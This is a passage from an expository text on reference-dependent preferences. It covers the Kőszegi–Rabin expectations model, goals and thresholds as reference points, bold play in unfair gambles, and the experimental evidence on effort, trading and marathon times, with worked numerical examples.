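The investor in Ingersoll and Jin's model still postpones selling at a loss. The pain of realising the loss is immediate, while the later gains take time and may never come, so the best rule is to sell only when the price has risen or fallen by a certain percentage. Ingersoll and Jin tested this against a well-known set of trading records, in which 54% of completed trades ended in a gain, averaging 28%, and the rest in a loss, averaging 23%. Investors took 15% of their opportunities to realise a gain and 10% of their opportunities to realise a loss. If investors sell at a 28% gain or a 23% loss, the model predicts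 that 58% of sales will be at a gain, and that investors will take 14% of their opportunities to realise gains and 11% of those to realise losses. These predictions are close to the records, but matching average behaviour doesn't show that individual investors follow the rule.

An investor with these selling points who bought at 100 would sell at 77 and close the account. Until then the loss is unrealised, and any temptation to gamble remains. Someone else can close the account sooner. Merkle and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Weber and Camerer in which automatic sales at the end of each period significantly reduced the disposition effect. A reward function could force a similar reset. The experimenter likewise decided when participants in Imas's experiment had to open the envelope.

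## Expectations as reference points

Closing an account moves the reference point to what the agent has now. An agent can also compare its wealth with money it expected but never received. Someone who expected a salary of $50,000 and receives $40,000 will probably count that as a loss, even if they earned $35,000 the year before. An agent with an expectations-based reference point measures gains and losses relative to the outcomes it recently expected, weighted by their probabilities.

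*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) gives the standard version of this idea. Even *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), which proposes a rival, calls it the most prominent model that explains where the reference point comes from. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that in nearly all the experiments that seemed to show people judging outcomes against the status quo, the subjects could expect to keep the status quo, so the results fit either account. The two accounts differ when someone misses a concert they had expected to attend. That person owns as much as someone who never planned to go, so a status quo theory cannot explain why only the first is disappointed.

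### Comparing an outcome with everything that was expected

In the model, an agent with wealth w and reference wealth r has utility

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

The first term, m(w), is consumption utility, the ordinary utility of having w regardless of what the agent expected. The second term is gain-loss utility, in which μ has the same shape as prospect theory's value function. For modest sums, m is nearly linear, so we can write w for m(w).

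If the agent was unsure what to expect, it compares the outcome with each outcome it thought possible and averages the results. Suppose it expected either $0 or $100, with equal chances, and receives $50. It feels a gain of $50 relative to $0 and a loss of $50 relative to $100. The loss weighs more, so the net effect is unpleasant. If the outcome is uncertain too, the agent also averages over the possible outcomes. As in the running example, the averages use the probabilities without transforming them into decision weights.

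Expectations have less influence on risk attitudes when the stakes are large, because consumption utility then dominates. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin consider an agent facing an even chance of ending up with $999,900 or $1,000,100. If it had expected $1,000,000, it would pay about $9 to avoid the risk. If it had expected $1,000,100, it would give up the gamble only for about $33 more than the gamble's average value. But if the same agent faced an even chance of $500,000 or $1,500,000, it would pay between $128,000 and $136,000 to avoid the risk, whatever it had expected. This partly answers Barberis's objection that people close to ruin should become more careful.

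### Plans and the expectations they create

An agent's expectations depend partly on what it plans to do, and what it wants to do depends on its expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the agent foresees both correctly, so it can expect to do only what it will be willing to do. They define three solution concepts.

- An unacclimating personal equilibrium is a plan that the agent will want to carry out, given that it has been expecting to.
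- A preferred personal equilibrium is the best of these plans, judged by the agent's expected utility beforehand.
- A choice-acclimating personal equilibrium applies when the agent commits itself long before the outcome. Its expectations then have time to adjust to the choice, so it picks whichever option is best once expected.

Their example is an agent who has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can buy full insurance instead. Assume that consumption utility is linear, that a gain adds its own size to utility, and that a loss subtracts three times its size. Consumption utility also counts each dollar once, so a loss matters twice as much as a gain overall, as in the running example. These assumptions give the values below for premiums of $55 and $80.

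| Premium | Plan | Value of keeping to the plan | Value of switching at the last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | Insure | −55 | −90 |
| $55 | Take the gamble | −100 | −115 |
| $80 | Insure | −80 | −40 |
| $80 | Take the gamble | −100 | −190 |

The −55 in the first row is just the premium, because an agent that expected to pay $55 feels no loss when it does. The gamble costs $50 on average, but an agent that expected to gamble also feels a loss of 100 in a quarter of the comparisons and a gain of 100 in another quarter. Together, these take off a further 50.

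At a premium of $55, insuring and gambling are both unacclimating equilibria, meaning that the agent will carry out whichever plan it expects to follow. Insuring is the preferred equilibrium because its value of −55 is better than the −100 from gambling.

At a premium of $80, the agent would still be better off insured, but it can't rely on itself to buy the policy. Once it expected to pay $80, it would see the gamble as an even chance of gaining $80 or losing $20, and would take it. Gambling is the only plan it can expect to carry out, and that gives it an expected utility of −100. If it could sign the policy months ahead, it would insure and get −80, which is the choice-acclimating equilibrium.

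Early commitment can make an agent so cautious that it refuses a free lottery ticket. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 36 in a draw next year would add 3.6 to the agent's average wealth, but expecting the draw would reduce its gain-loss utility by 6.48, because not winning would then feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a remark by Frederick and Loewenstein that a small chance of release may make prison harder to bear, and experiments in which people valued a gamble below its worst outcome. They also doubt that people generally foresee how much raising their hopes will hurt. If people don't foresee this, most would take the ticket.

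### A setback the agent half expected

In the running example, the agent has 64 and a 0.1 chance of winning 36. If it expected to have 100 but never owned that much, the model treats it just as if it had lost 36. To keep the figures comparable with earlier ones, the calculation uses only gain-loss utility, with the same square-root function.

Let q be the probability the agent had given to ending up with 100, and 1 − q the probability it had given to 64. Refusing the long shot leaves it with 64, which is worth −12q. If it accepts and wins, it gains 6 relative to the 64 it thought possible and nothing relative to 100. If it loses a stake s, it is 36 + s below 100 and s below 64. The largest acceptable stake solves

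0.1 × 6(1 − q) − 0.9 × [2q√(36 + s) + 2(1 − q)√s] = −12q.

The last column gives the stake for an agent that uses the average of its expectations as a single fixed reference point.

| Probability the agent gave to 100 | Largest acceptable stake | Stake if it measures from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.44 | 8.44 |
| 90% | 5.51 | 8.94 |
| 80% | 3.48 | 8.56 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 6.50 |
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

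The fair stake is 4. An agent that had given the setback an even chance will risk about a tenth as much as an agent surprised by it, and much less than an agent whose reference point is fixed at the average of 82.

The difference comes from the kink in the value function at the reference point, where the slope changes abruptly from gains to losses. Measured from 82, an agent with 64 is already 18 down, on the flat part of the curve, so losing another 4 lowers its utility by only 0.90. An agent that thought 64 quite possible has one of its reference points at 64, where the curve is steepest. Losing 4 lowers its utility by 0.65 measured from 100 and by 4 measured from 64, an average of 2.32. Averaging the expectations first would remove the kink at 64 and most of the agent's caution with it. Older theories of disappointment, such as Bell's and Gul's, do reduce the expected lottery to a single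 number, and Kőszegi and Rabin list this as a main difference from their own theory.

The square root again exaggerates the effect. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the agent stakes 4.58 if it had been certain of getting 100, and 4.15, 3.74 and 2.68 if it had put the chance at 90%, 80% and 50%. Adding consumption utility also moves the stakes closer to the fair price. If each unit of wealth is worth one unit of consumption utility, the square-root agent stakes 4.59 after a setback it had thought impossible and 3.02 after one it had given a 50% chance. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that the size of consumption utility relative to gain-loss utility is a substantive assumption.

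### When foresight reduces gambling

Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that someone who foresees a good chance of losing money will be less willing to gamble to break even. House and share owners usually expect to make money, so they will gamble when prices unexpectedly fall. Someone who buys a share knowing it is very risky will take a loss more calmly. The running example supports this, but only under certain conditions.

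The agent must have given the setback a substantial probability. In the square-root version, its stake falls below the fair 4 only if it thought the setback at least 17% likely (14% with the exponent of 0.88). An agent that gave the setback a 5% chance will still accept worse-than-fair bets after it happens.

An agent's beliefs must also have become its reference point by the time it chooses. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the reference point lags behind beliefs. They suggest that a person who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-awaited $100 isn't coming will believe it at once but still feel the missing $100 as a loss. They don't specify how long the lag lasts, only that the relevant expectations are those held between the time the person first focused on the decision and shortly before the outcome. In *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points*, März (2016) reports an experiment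 in which a simple change in how a problem was framed altered the moment of first focus, and therefore the reference point.

Finally, the agent must not have been planning to gamble. Suppose it gave the setback a 20% chance and planned to take the long shot if the setback happened. It then expected to have 100 with probability 0.82 and 64 − s with probability 0.18. Because it never expected to stay at 64, there is no kink there to discourage the gamble, and losing the stake leaves it at a level it had expected as a possibility. The largest stake it will accept rises from 3.48 to 5.67, back above the fair price. For any stake between 3.48 and 5.67, refusing and gambling are both unacclimating equilibria, and what the agent does depends on what it had expected to do. On gain-loss utility alone, it even prefers planning to gamble, because a second chance at 100 makes the final outcome slightly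 more predictable. With a 50% chance of the setback, planning to gamble raises the largest stake from 0.86 to 2.61, still below the fair price.

This is a case of a more general result. Kőszegi and Rabin prove, for straight-line gain-loss utility, that an agent that expected risk is never less willing to take a given bet than one that expected a certain outcome. In their numerical example, the agent would pay $9 to avoid a $100 risk if it had expected a certain $1,000,000, but only 2 cents if it had expected anything from $990,000 to $1,010,000. A foreseen setback can therefore calm an agent, while being used to large swings pushes it towards neutrality about small risks. A neutral agent would not overpay for a small long shot, but it would take one at a fair price.

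There is little direct evidence on foreseen and unforeseen setbacks. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Post and colleagues of the television game *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants hold a case containing an unknown prize and a "bank" offers them money to give it up. Contestants who had bad news in recent rounds rejected better offers than others did. They had lost only money they could have hoped for, not money they owned, so this is a fairly clean example of disappointment leading to risk-taking. In a study by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, by contrast, students earned money in one session and were warned that they could lose money in a second session weeks later. In the second session, most were risk-averse, even about very likely losses. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute this to anticipation, though ordinary adaptation over weeks of owning the money could have had the same effect.

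Insurance offers more evidence about risks that people anticipate. In Sydnor's data, homeowners typically paid about $100 more a year to lower their deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, from $1,000 to $500. They had a 5% chance of a claim, so the lower deductible saved them at most $25 a year on average. An agent that measures from the status quo would count the premium as a loss, and Kőszegi and Rabin report that typical versions of prospect theory predict that people will choose the higher deductible. But an agent that has budgeted for the premium doesn't count it as a loss, and will pay much more than the expected saving to reduce the loss it would feel from a claim.

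### Optimistic forecasts

If expectations can soften a setback, they can also create one. An agent that has always had 64 but confidently forecasts 100 will pay 8.44 for a long shot worth 4, and no one looking at its wealth would see why. (An agent able to choose its own forecasts would have a reason to keep them low, which matters for the design of reward functions.)

In *When a gain becomes a loss*, Trueblood and Sussman tested this with a gamble very close to a long shot. They asked 196 people online to imagine various financial positions, predict their assets in a year, and choose one of two accounts for half of their current assets. One account paid 2% interest, and the other paid none but gave a 0.8% chance of a prize large enough to make the average returns equal. With assets of $67,000, for example, the choice was between a certain $670 and a 1 in 125 chance of $83,750.

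Most people predicted growth of more than 2%. If that prediction is their reference point, the safe account is a sure loss, and the lottery account gives them a small chance of avoiding it. People chose the lottery account a little more than a third of the time, and more often for the positions where the group had predicted faster growth. Prospect theory with predicted growth as the reference point fitted the choices clearly better than a version with a reference point of zero. Versions with random reference points, or with the predictions shuffled between positions, fitted no better than the version with zero. A second experiment gave the same ranking.

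The support is weaker than those comparisons suggest. Individual predictions were too noisy to use, so Trueblood and Sussman assigned every participant the group's median prediction for each position. Those medians were highest where assets were smallest, and people may be more willing to play a lottery with small sums. The choices were also hypothetical.

Their survey of 4,606 Americans in the summer of 2020 avoids the first problem, because people predicted changes in their own assets. They then divided an imaginary $1,000 between a share index and a bond paying a certain 2%. After controlling for income and stock market expectations, people who expected their assets to grow by at least 2% put about 5 percentage points more into shares than people who expected a fall. People who expected growth between 0 and 2% put in about 2 points less than those who expected a fall. The theory predicts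 a jump at the bond's own rate, since that is where the bond turns from a gain into a loss. Still, people who are doing well may be able to afford more risk for reasons that income doesn't capture.

### Experiments on effort

Most experiments on the Kőszegi–Rabin model have studied effort, trading and prices rather than long shots. They test whether expectations serve as a reference point at all, which they must for foresight to affect gambling.

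The best-known experiment on expectations as reference points is *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, by Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011). Its 120 subjects counted zeros in tables of digits for 20 cents a table and could stop whenever they liked. Each then had an even chance of receiving either what they had earned or a fixed sum, which was €3 for one group and €7 for the other. If expectations act as reference points, someone who might have received €7 should feel a loss on collecting only €4, and so should keep counting longer. The €7 group worked longer and earned more, with p-values just under 0.05.

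Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, reviews the evidence for this result. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 318 people and found an effect 36% as large, which was not statistically significant. The model predicts no difference outside the range from €3 to €7, but some of the original difference lay there. Subjects also didn't know that the fixed sum had been assigned at random, so they may have taken it as a hint about how much work the experimenters thought reasonable.

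*The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (Gneezy, Goette and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which three of the groups knew that the alternative to their earnings might be $0 or $14, and only the probabilities differed between them. As the chance of $14 rose from one eighth to two eighths to three eighths, average earnings fell from $7.35 to $4.86 and then rose to $8.34. An agent that follows its preferred equilibrium should never work less as that chance rises, and an agent with no reference point shouldn't respond to it. Heffetz remarks that no known model explains the dip. With about 30 people in each group, chance may have contributed, although both changes were statistically significant by the usual standard.

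This task cannot refute the looser equilibrium concept. Many levels of effort are unacclimating equilibria for any given probability, and the ranges for different probabilities overlap, so people could work more, less or the same as expectations rise without contradicting the theory. The concept makes a testable prediction here only with the added assumption that people pick their best plan.

### Do people have to feel the odds?

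The results of trading experiments conflict more sharply. Ericson and Fuster gave people a mug and told them they had either a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. If expectations set the reference point, people who expect to keep the mug should become more attached to it. Among 45 people who saw a coin decide their group, 77% of those with a 10% chance chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance. But in an earlier run with 63 people, who hadn't been told that the odds were random, the pattern was reversed, at 38% and 71%. At about the same time, Heffetz and List independently ran a theoretically equivalent experiment, followed by two more. Across all three, with 560 people in total, they mostly found small differences in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

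Heffetz suspected that people had understood the probabilities without absorbing them. In new experiments, people first rolled a die 18 times and coloured in squares to record the results. Some coloured outcomes that matched their odds of being able to trade, while others coloured odd and even numbers, which had nothing to do with those odds. The table pools these results with Heffetz and List's, for 822 people in all. It shows the endowment effect, which is how much more often people chose an item if a coin flip had assigned it to them.

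| Preparation | Expected to be able to trade | Expected to keep the item |
|---|---|---|
| None, or the irrelevant demonstration | 21 points | 7 points |
| Demonstration of the real odds | 2 points | 20 points |

The pattern matches the model when the real odds are demonstrated. The contrast between the rows has a p-value of 0.02, which Heffetz calls suggestive, reserving "significant" for values below 0.005. The effect in the follow-up study was in the same direction but smaller (9 points, compared with 20).

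When Heffetz added similar demonstrations to the counting task, they made no reliable difference. In the version with the most realistic practice, where people flipped the coin and rolled the die that would settle their pay, those with the better chance of $14 earned $6.36 on average and the others $5.14 (p = 0.18). So "sinking in" may reconcile the theory with the results on trading but not with those on the counting task. If Heffetz is right about trading, people who are told that they face a one-in-five chance of a setback may not be prepared for it until they have seen it happen a few times, even if only in a demonstration.

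Other experiments give conflicting evidence on how fast the reference point moves. Gill and Prowse had pairs of people compete at a task and concluded that the second player's reference point adjusted almost instantly to the effort that player had just chosen. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, tested whether an earlier hope still affected people after a small disappointment. Each of 65 students had a 10% or 70% chance of winning a water bottle and drew a marble to find out if they had won. Smith then asked the losers what they would pay for a bottle and the winners what they would sell theirs for.

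The losers with a 70% chance had much more to be disappointed about, and with typical parameters the model predicts that they would offer about 55% more than the other losers. They offered $4.22 on average, while the others offered $4.12. Owning the bottle raised its value by about $3. Smith argues that an effect of the predicted size should have shown up, since the effect of ownership did. But the comparison between losers rests on 29 people whose offers varied widely. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −$2.70 to +$2.90, which includes the predicted gap of about $2.25. The experiment suggests, but can't establish, that a hope can fade within minutes of the draw.

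A test of price expectations was also inconclusive. Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung (2022), in *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences*, gave people a mug and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it, while varying the price in a separate scenario where they had to sell. The model predicts that asking prices will fall as the forced price rises. They did, by between 0.79 and 2.06 Australian dollars, but the effect was not statistically significant. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025.

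### People who are not loss-averse

The most promising explanation for these mixed results is that the experimenters averaged over people who should respond in opposite ways. Smith's formula for what a buyer will pay makes this easy to see. If the buyer values the bottle at v and had a probability q of winning it, and gain-loss utility has the same weight as consumption utility, the highest price is

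v × [2 + q(λ − 1)] / (1 + λ).

For λ = 3, raising q from 0.1 to 0.7 raises the price from 0.55v to 0.85v. For λ = 0.5, which describes someone who cares more about gains than losses, the same change lowers the price from 1.30v to 1.10v. In a group with both kinds of people, the average price might hardly change even if everyone used their expectations as the reference point.

In experiments on effort and trading, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026, *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*) therefore measured people's attitudes to gains and losses before changing their expectations. Attitudes varied substantially, and loss aversion was far from universal. The effect of expectations varied with those attitudes, as the model predicts. An earlier version of the project, *Heterogeneity of Loss Aversion and Expectations-Based Reference Points* (2018), reported a similar pattern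 among 607 people. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points* reported it in an experiment and its exact replication.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues measured the attitudes separately instead of inferring them from the responses. This matters because a theory that allows people to respond in either direction could explain almost any average. Their study is the best evidence so far that expectations act as a reference point. But it doesn't show that everyone uses expectations, and most of Baillon and colleagues' subjects used the status quo or the security level instead.

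How much foresight curbs an agent's appetite for long shots also depends on its loss aversion. In the running example, λ has no effect after a complete surprise, and every agent will stake up to 8.44. But λ matters if the agent had given 64 some probability, because its caution then depends on how much it minds falling below 64. An agent that gave the setback an even chance will stake up to 3.06 if λ = 0.5, but only 0.86 if λ = 2. If the agent with λ = 0.5 gave the setback only a 20% chance, it will stake up to 5.28. It still overpays, though that much warning would stop a loss-averse agent from doing so.

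## Goals and targets as reference points

An agent can also compare its position with a goal, something it has never had and doesn't expect to have but is trying to reach. A saver may aim for the deposit on a house, a runner for a time under four hours, and a debtor for the sum due on Friday. A goal can affect choices in the same way as the reference points described so far, and also in two other ways that lead to very different stakes.

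### Neutral points, jumps and thresholds

Suppose the agent has 64 and its goal is 100. If the goal is the neutral point of the S-shaped value function, the agent behaves as if it had owned 100 and lost 36. It will stake up to 8.44 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36.

Alternatively, value may jump at the goal. The agent then values every unit of wealth equally, but gets a fixed bonus B for having at least 100. Anderson and Green's chess model, with its bonus for a new personal best, has this form. If the agent is a distance d below the goal and a win would carry it exactly there, its largest acceptable stake is

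s = p × (d + B) / (1 − p).

A bonus worth 40 units of wealth gives the same stake as before, 8.44. An agent can therefore overpay for a long shot without having a convex value function or disliking losses more than it likes gains.

Finally, the agent may care only about whether it reaches the goal. If the goal is 100, it values 99 no more than zero, and 1,000 no more than 100. If the long shot is its only way to reach 100, it will stake all 64, because any money it held back would be worth nothing to it.

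The three agents respond differently to a prize that falls short of the goal. Suppose an agent has a one-in-ten chance of winning 30, which would leave it with 94. The fair stake is 3.33. The agent with the S-shaped function will stake up to 4.89, because winning would still bring it closer to its neutral point. The agent with the bonus will stake at most 3.33, and the threshold agent doesn't care whether it wins.

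### Bold play

Shepp (2009) explains the threshold objective with a story from a book on gambling by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler must repay the mafia in full or be killed, and can raise the missing money only at a casino. The gambler therefore wants to maximise the chance of reaching the target.

Dubins and Savage proved that when the bets are unfair, "bold play" is optimal. The gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares this with timid play, in which the gambler makes the minimum bet every time. For a single bet with a chance p of doubling the stake, let q = 1 − p. With bets of 1, a gambler who starts with x reaches a target of a with probability

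[(q/p)^x − 1] / [(q/p)^a − 1].

An even-money bet at American roulette wins with probability 18/38. A gambler who wants to turn 25 into 100 by bold play must win twice in a row, staking 25 and then 50, so the probability of success is (18/38)², or 22.4%. For fixed bets, the gambler's ruin formula gives the probability of reaching the target, with money measured in units of the bet.

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100 from 25 | Average number of bets | Average loss |
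|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 474 | 24.97 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 59 | 15.40 |
| 25 | 21.2% | 2.9 | 3.80 |
| Bold play | 22.4% | 1.5 | 2.56 |

The casino keeps, on average, one nineteenth of every unit staked. A timid gambler stakes the same money again and again and loses nearly all of it this way. A bold gambler stakes much less in total, so more of the original 25 goes towards a chance of success.

If the odds favour the gambler, small bets work better than bold play. With a win probability of 20/38, a gambler who starts with 25 and aims for 100 succeeds only 27.7% of the time with bold play, but 92.8% of the time with bets of 1. Siegrist shows that if there is a minimum bet, always betting that minimum (timid play) is optimal, and that without a minimum the gambler can get as close to certain success as they like by betting small enough amounts. A threshold agent is therefore not drawn to risk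 for its own sake. If the bets are fair, all strategies that end at either zero or the target are equally good, and the same gambler succeeds a quarter of the time.

Even in unfair games, the gambler doesn't always have to make the largest useful bet. With 64 and a target of 100, bold play stakes 36 and succeeds with a probability of about 60.5%. Siegrist describes a second strategy that does exactly as well, which starts by staking 14 and tries to reach 100 without falling below 50. When stakes are limited, making the largest permitted bet can be a mistake. Schweinsberg, in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, reports that always making that bet is optimal if the limit is 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on of the target, but proves that it isn't if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target. From some starting points, betting slightly less leaves enough money after a loss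 to reach the target with one fewer win.

Dubins and Savage's result also covers bets at longer odds. If a bet pays nine times the stake, a bold gambler who has 64 and wants 100 stakes only 4, since that is enough to win the missing 36. The threshold agent would pay all 64 for the same chance if it had to, but it won't offer more than the 4 required.

The agent's willingness to pay also depends on what it can do if it loses. Suppose it can make as many fair bets as it likes after the long shot. Its chance of reaching 100 is then 1% for each unit it owns. Each unit it loses lowers that chance, so it will pay no more than the fair price of 4. If it can play roulette afterwards instead, it will pay up to about 4.4. It stakes 64 because it has a threshold to reach and the long shot is its last chance to reach it. Similarly, fund managers gamble much more when they have a single payday than when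 they can go on earning fees.

### Close to the goal and far from it

Distance from the goal affects the three kinds of agent differently. In the first three rows of the table, the prize would take the agent exactly to 100. In the last two, the agent already has at least 100, and the prize is 36. The chance of winning is always one in ten, and there are no later bets.

| Wealth | Prize | Fair stake | Neutral point at 100 | Bonus of 40 at 100 | Threshold only |
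|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 8.89 | 18.77 | 13.33 | 20 |
| 64 | 36 | 4.00 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 64 |
| 96 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 4.89 | 96 |
| 100 | 36 | 4.00 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 102 | 36 | 4.00 | 1.21 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The agent with the S-shaped function always pays 2.11 times the fair stake for a chance to reach its goal exactly. With a fixed bonus, the multiple rises from 1.5 at 20 to 11 at 96 as the agent gets closer to the goal, because the bonus stays the same while the ordinary value of the prize shrinks.

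All three become extremely cautious at 100, and also just below it if a safe option would get them there. An agent with 96 has no reason to give up a certain 4 for a one-in-ten chance of 4. But if the safe option pays only 3, the threshold agent takes the gamble, because 99 is still a failure. The agent with the bonus also gambles, because the gamble is worth 4.4 to it. The agent with the S-shaped function takes the 3, because being one unit short is much less bad for it than being four units short.

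An agent slightly above its goal can afford to lose the excess. With 102, the agent with the bonus will stake up to 2 for its chance of winning 36, but not a penny more, although the fair stake is 4. The threshold agent will also risk the 2, but only because it has no use for either the stake or the prize. (A reward function that pays nothing extra beyond a target creates the same indifference.)

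An ordinary prize loses much of its appeal when an agent is far below its goal. The agent with the S-shaped function, holding 20, will pay only 4.66 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36, which is close to the fair price. It will pay more than twice the fair price for a chance of winning the full 80. A distant goal therefore increases the agent's appetite for long shots that could reach it much more than its appetite for bets in general.

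### Evidence from experiments and marathons

Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999) argue in *Goals as reference points* that goals work like the reference point in prospect theory, with the same loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. In one of their problems, which Collins also uses in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups and set themselves goals. If one aimed for 30 and the other for 40, and both stopped at 35, their results would be equivalent relative to their usual number, but relative to their goals the first would have a gain and the second a loss.

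*Goal-Induced Risk Taking in Negotiation and Decision Making* (Larrick, Heath and Wu, 2009) provides the most direct evidence on risk. In all three of its experiments, participants given a specific, challenging goal took more risk than those told to do their best. Larrick and colleagues explain this by a value function that is convex below the goal. But a bonus or a threshold would also make people take more risk whenever the cautious option fell short of the goal, so the result doesn't show which of the three explains the effect.

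Marathon runners provide better evidence on that point, though not on gambling. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, examined almost ten million finishing times and found that they bunch at round numbers, such as four hours. Runners plan for these times and adjust their effort near the finish to meet them. Rewards such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon do not explain the pattern, so a goal can affect behaviour even when no outside reward depends on it. Bunching could result from either a change in the slope of the value function at the goal or a jump in value there.

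In *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running*, Markle, Wu and colleagues (2018) examined how runners' satisfaction varied with how far they finished from their own time goals. Missing a goal reduced satisfaction more than beating it by the same margin increased it, but part of this difference came from a jump in satisfaction at the goal itself. If the same is true of money, people should overpay most for a chance to reach a target, relative to the fair price, when they are just short of it.

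A field study suggests that people don't always welcome the gamble a goal involves. Bhargava and Hyde (2023), in *Partition at Your Own Risk*, followed 20,133 employees of 18 North American firms who chose one of three productivity goals for the next one to three months. An employee might choose between $100 for 100 units, $300 for 110 and $600 for 120. The reward was all or nothing, so someone who chose 120 and produced 115 received nothing. Here, the top goal has a higher average reward than the middle one if the employee is more than half as likely to reach the top goal as the middle one.

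Nearly half the employees chose a lower goal than the one with the highest average reward. Those who produced at least enough for the lowest goal lost an average of $139 by this caution, or 46% of what they could have earned. They tended to be overconfident about reaching the high goal, so underestimating themselves does not explain their choices. Gain-loss utility did not explain the choices much better than the standard theory did.

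Bhargava and Hyde suggest that employees compare two goals by imagining three results: they reach neither goal, only the lower one, or both. If people lean towards treating the three as equally likely, they will overestimate the chance of reaching only the lower goal, which makes that goal look better. In an experiment, showing people the correct relative chances made them 48% more likely to choose the best goal.

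These results don't contradict the experiments by Larrick and colleagues, in which the experimenters set the goal. A challenging goal can make someone accept a long shot to reach it, but an employee who chooses their own goal can avoid needing one by aiming low.

### When gambling is the right plan

Taking more risk to reach a goal isn't necessarily a mistake. The debtor in Shepp's story would be foolish to play safe. Biologists make a similar argument about foraging. If a safe food source can't provide the energy an animal needs to survive, the animal should choose a more variable source with the same average yield.

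Jarecki and Rieskamp (2020), in *Prospect Theory and Optimal Risky Choices with Goals*, find the best plan for reaching a goal in a limited number of choices by reasoning backwards from the last choice. In their example, a person needs 14 points from two choices. The safe option gives 7 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise 4, and the risky one gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. Both average 6.4 points. The table shows the chance of success from the last choice.

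| Points after the first choice | Chance of reaching 14 with the safe option | Chance of reaching 14 with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 60% |
| 7 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Choosing the risky option first leads to 10 or 1 points and gives an overall 60% chance of success. Choosing the safe option first leads to 7 or 4 points and gives a 76% chance (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%). The best plan is therefore to start safely, stay safe after a good result and gamble after a bad one. The planner is maximising the chance of success, though this would look like gambling for resurrection to an observer who didn't know about the goal.

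In Jarecki and Rieskamp's experiment, 59 people made five choices in each of 63 rounds and were paid for randomly drawn rounds only if they had reached the goal. They chose the risky option 29% of the time when the goal was 20 points, 17% when it was 24 and 75% when it was 40. Part of the rise at 40 came from differences in the options' average payoffs. The risky option averaged more than the safe one when the goal was 40 (8 points against 6.8), but less than half as much when the goal was 20 or 24. After Jarecki and Rieskamp controlled for the difference in averages, the risky option's effect on the chance of reaching the goal still predicted people's choices.

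People made the optimal choice 75% of the time, leaving out cases where both options were equally good. Someone who ignored the goal and maximised their average points would have agreed with the optimal plan about 70% of the time, so much of that agreement required no planning. Jarecki and Rieskamp therefore tested a simpler rule based on prospect theory, in which the reference point for the next choice is

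r = (goal − current points) / (number of choices left).

A person who needs 14 points from two choices measures each option against 7. If the first choice yields only 4, they measure the second against the remaining 10. Almost every result then counts as a loss, and because the value function is convex over losses, the risky option becomes attractive.

This reference point moves in the opposite direction to one that adapts. Suppose the agent has 64 and must reach 100 by a deadline. With four periods left, it needs 9 per period, so it measures from 73 and will stake up to 4.12 on the usual long shot. If it still has 64 with two periods left, it will measure from 82 and stake up to 6.50. In the last period, it will measure from 100 and stake up to 8.44. If the agent instead began with a reference point of 100 after its fall and closed half the gap to 64 each period, it would go through the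 same reference points and maximum stakes in reverse order, so a deadline can sustain an appetite for long shots that adaptation would have reduced.

In a separate set of single choices, the rule was the best predictor for 37 of the 59 people, a version of the optimal plan that allowed for errors was best for 11, and random choice was best for 11. Those single choices were unpaid, however, and only 56% of them were optimal. In the paid rounds, the optimal plan fitted slightly better after a correction for the rule's extra parameters. People may have needed some experience with a round to plan well.

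Marbacher, Jarecki and Rieskamp (2021), in *How Goals Erase Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, tested whether a goal replaces the usual boundary between gains and losses. In some problems, 100 people had to collect enough points, and in others they had to avoid losing too many. The chances of success were the same in both versions, and people chose the risky option 48% to 49% of the time in both. If they had judged outcomes from zero points, they should have taken more risk with losses, as in the experiments on framing without a goal.

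This is good evidence that the goal mattered more than the labels, but both the optimal plan and the moving reference point predict that result. Making the goal harder raised the share of risky choices only from 48% to 50%. People reached the goal in 52% of problems, while the optimal plan would have succeeded in 63%, so they were far from planning perfectly. To show that a goal distorts choices, an experimenter would need to set a goal that carries no reward and see whether people accept lower average earnings to reach it.

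### A minimum, a status quo and a goal

People with a goal may still care about where they are now, or about an amount they must not fall below. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, conclude from a review that people may use several reference points at once. The marathon data suggest the same, since runners' satisfaction depended on their previous and best times as well as their goals.

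*The use of multiple reference points in risky decision making* (Koop and Johnson, 2012) reports two experiments in which people could use a minimum requirement, the status quo and a goal in a single decision. They most often chose the option with the best chance of reaching these points, even when it was riskier, had a lower average outcome or went against the predictions of prospect theory. How much they used the goal and the minimum depended on how salient and certain these were.

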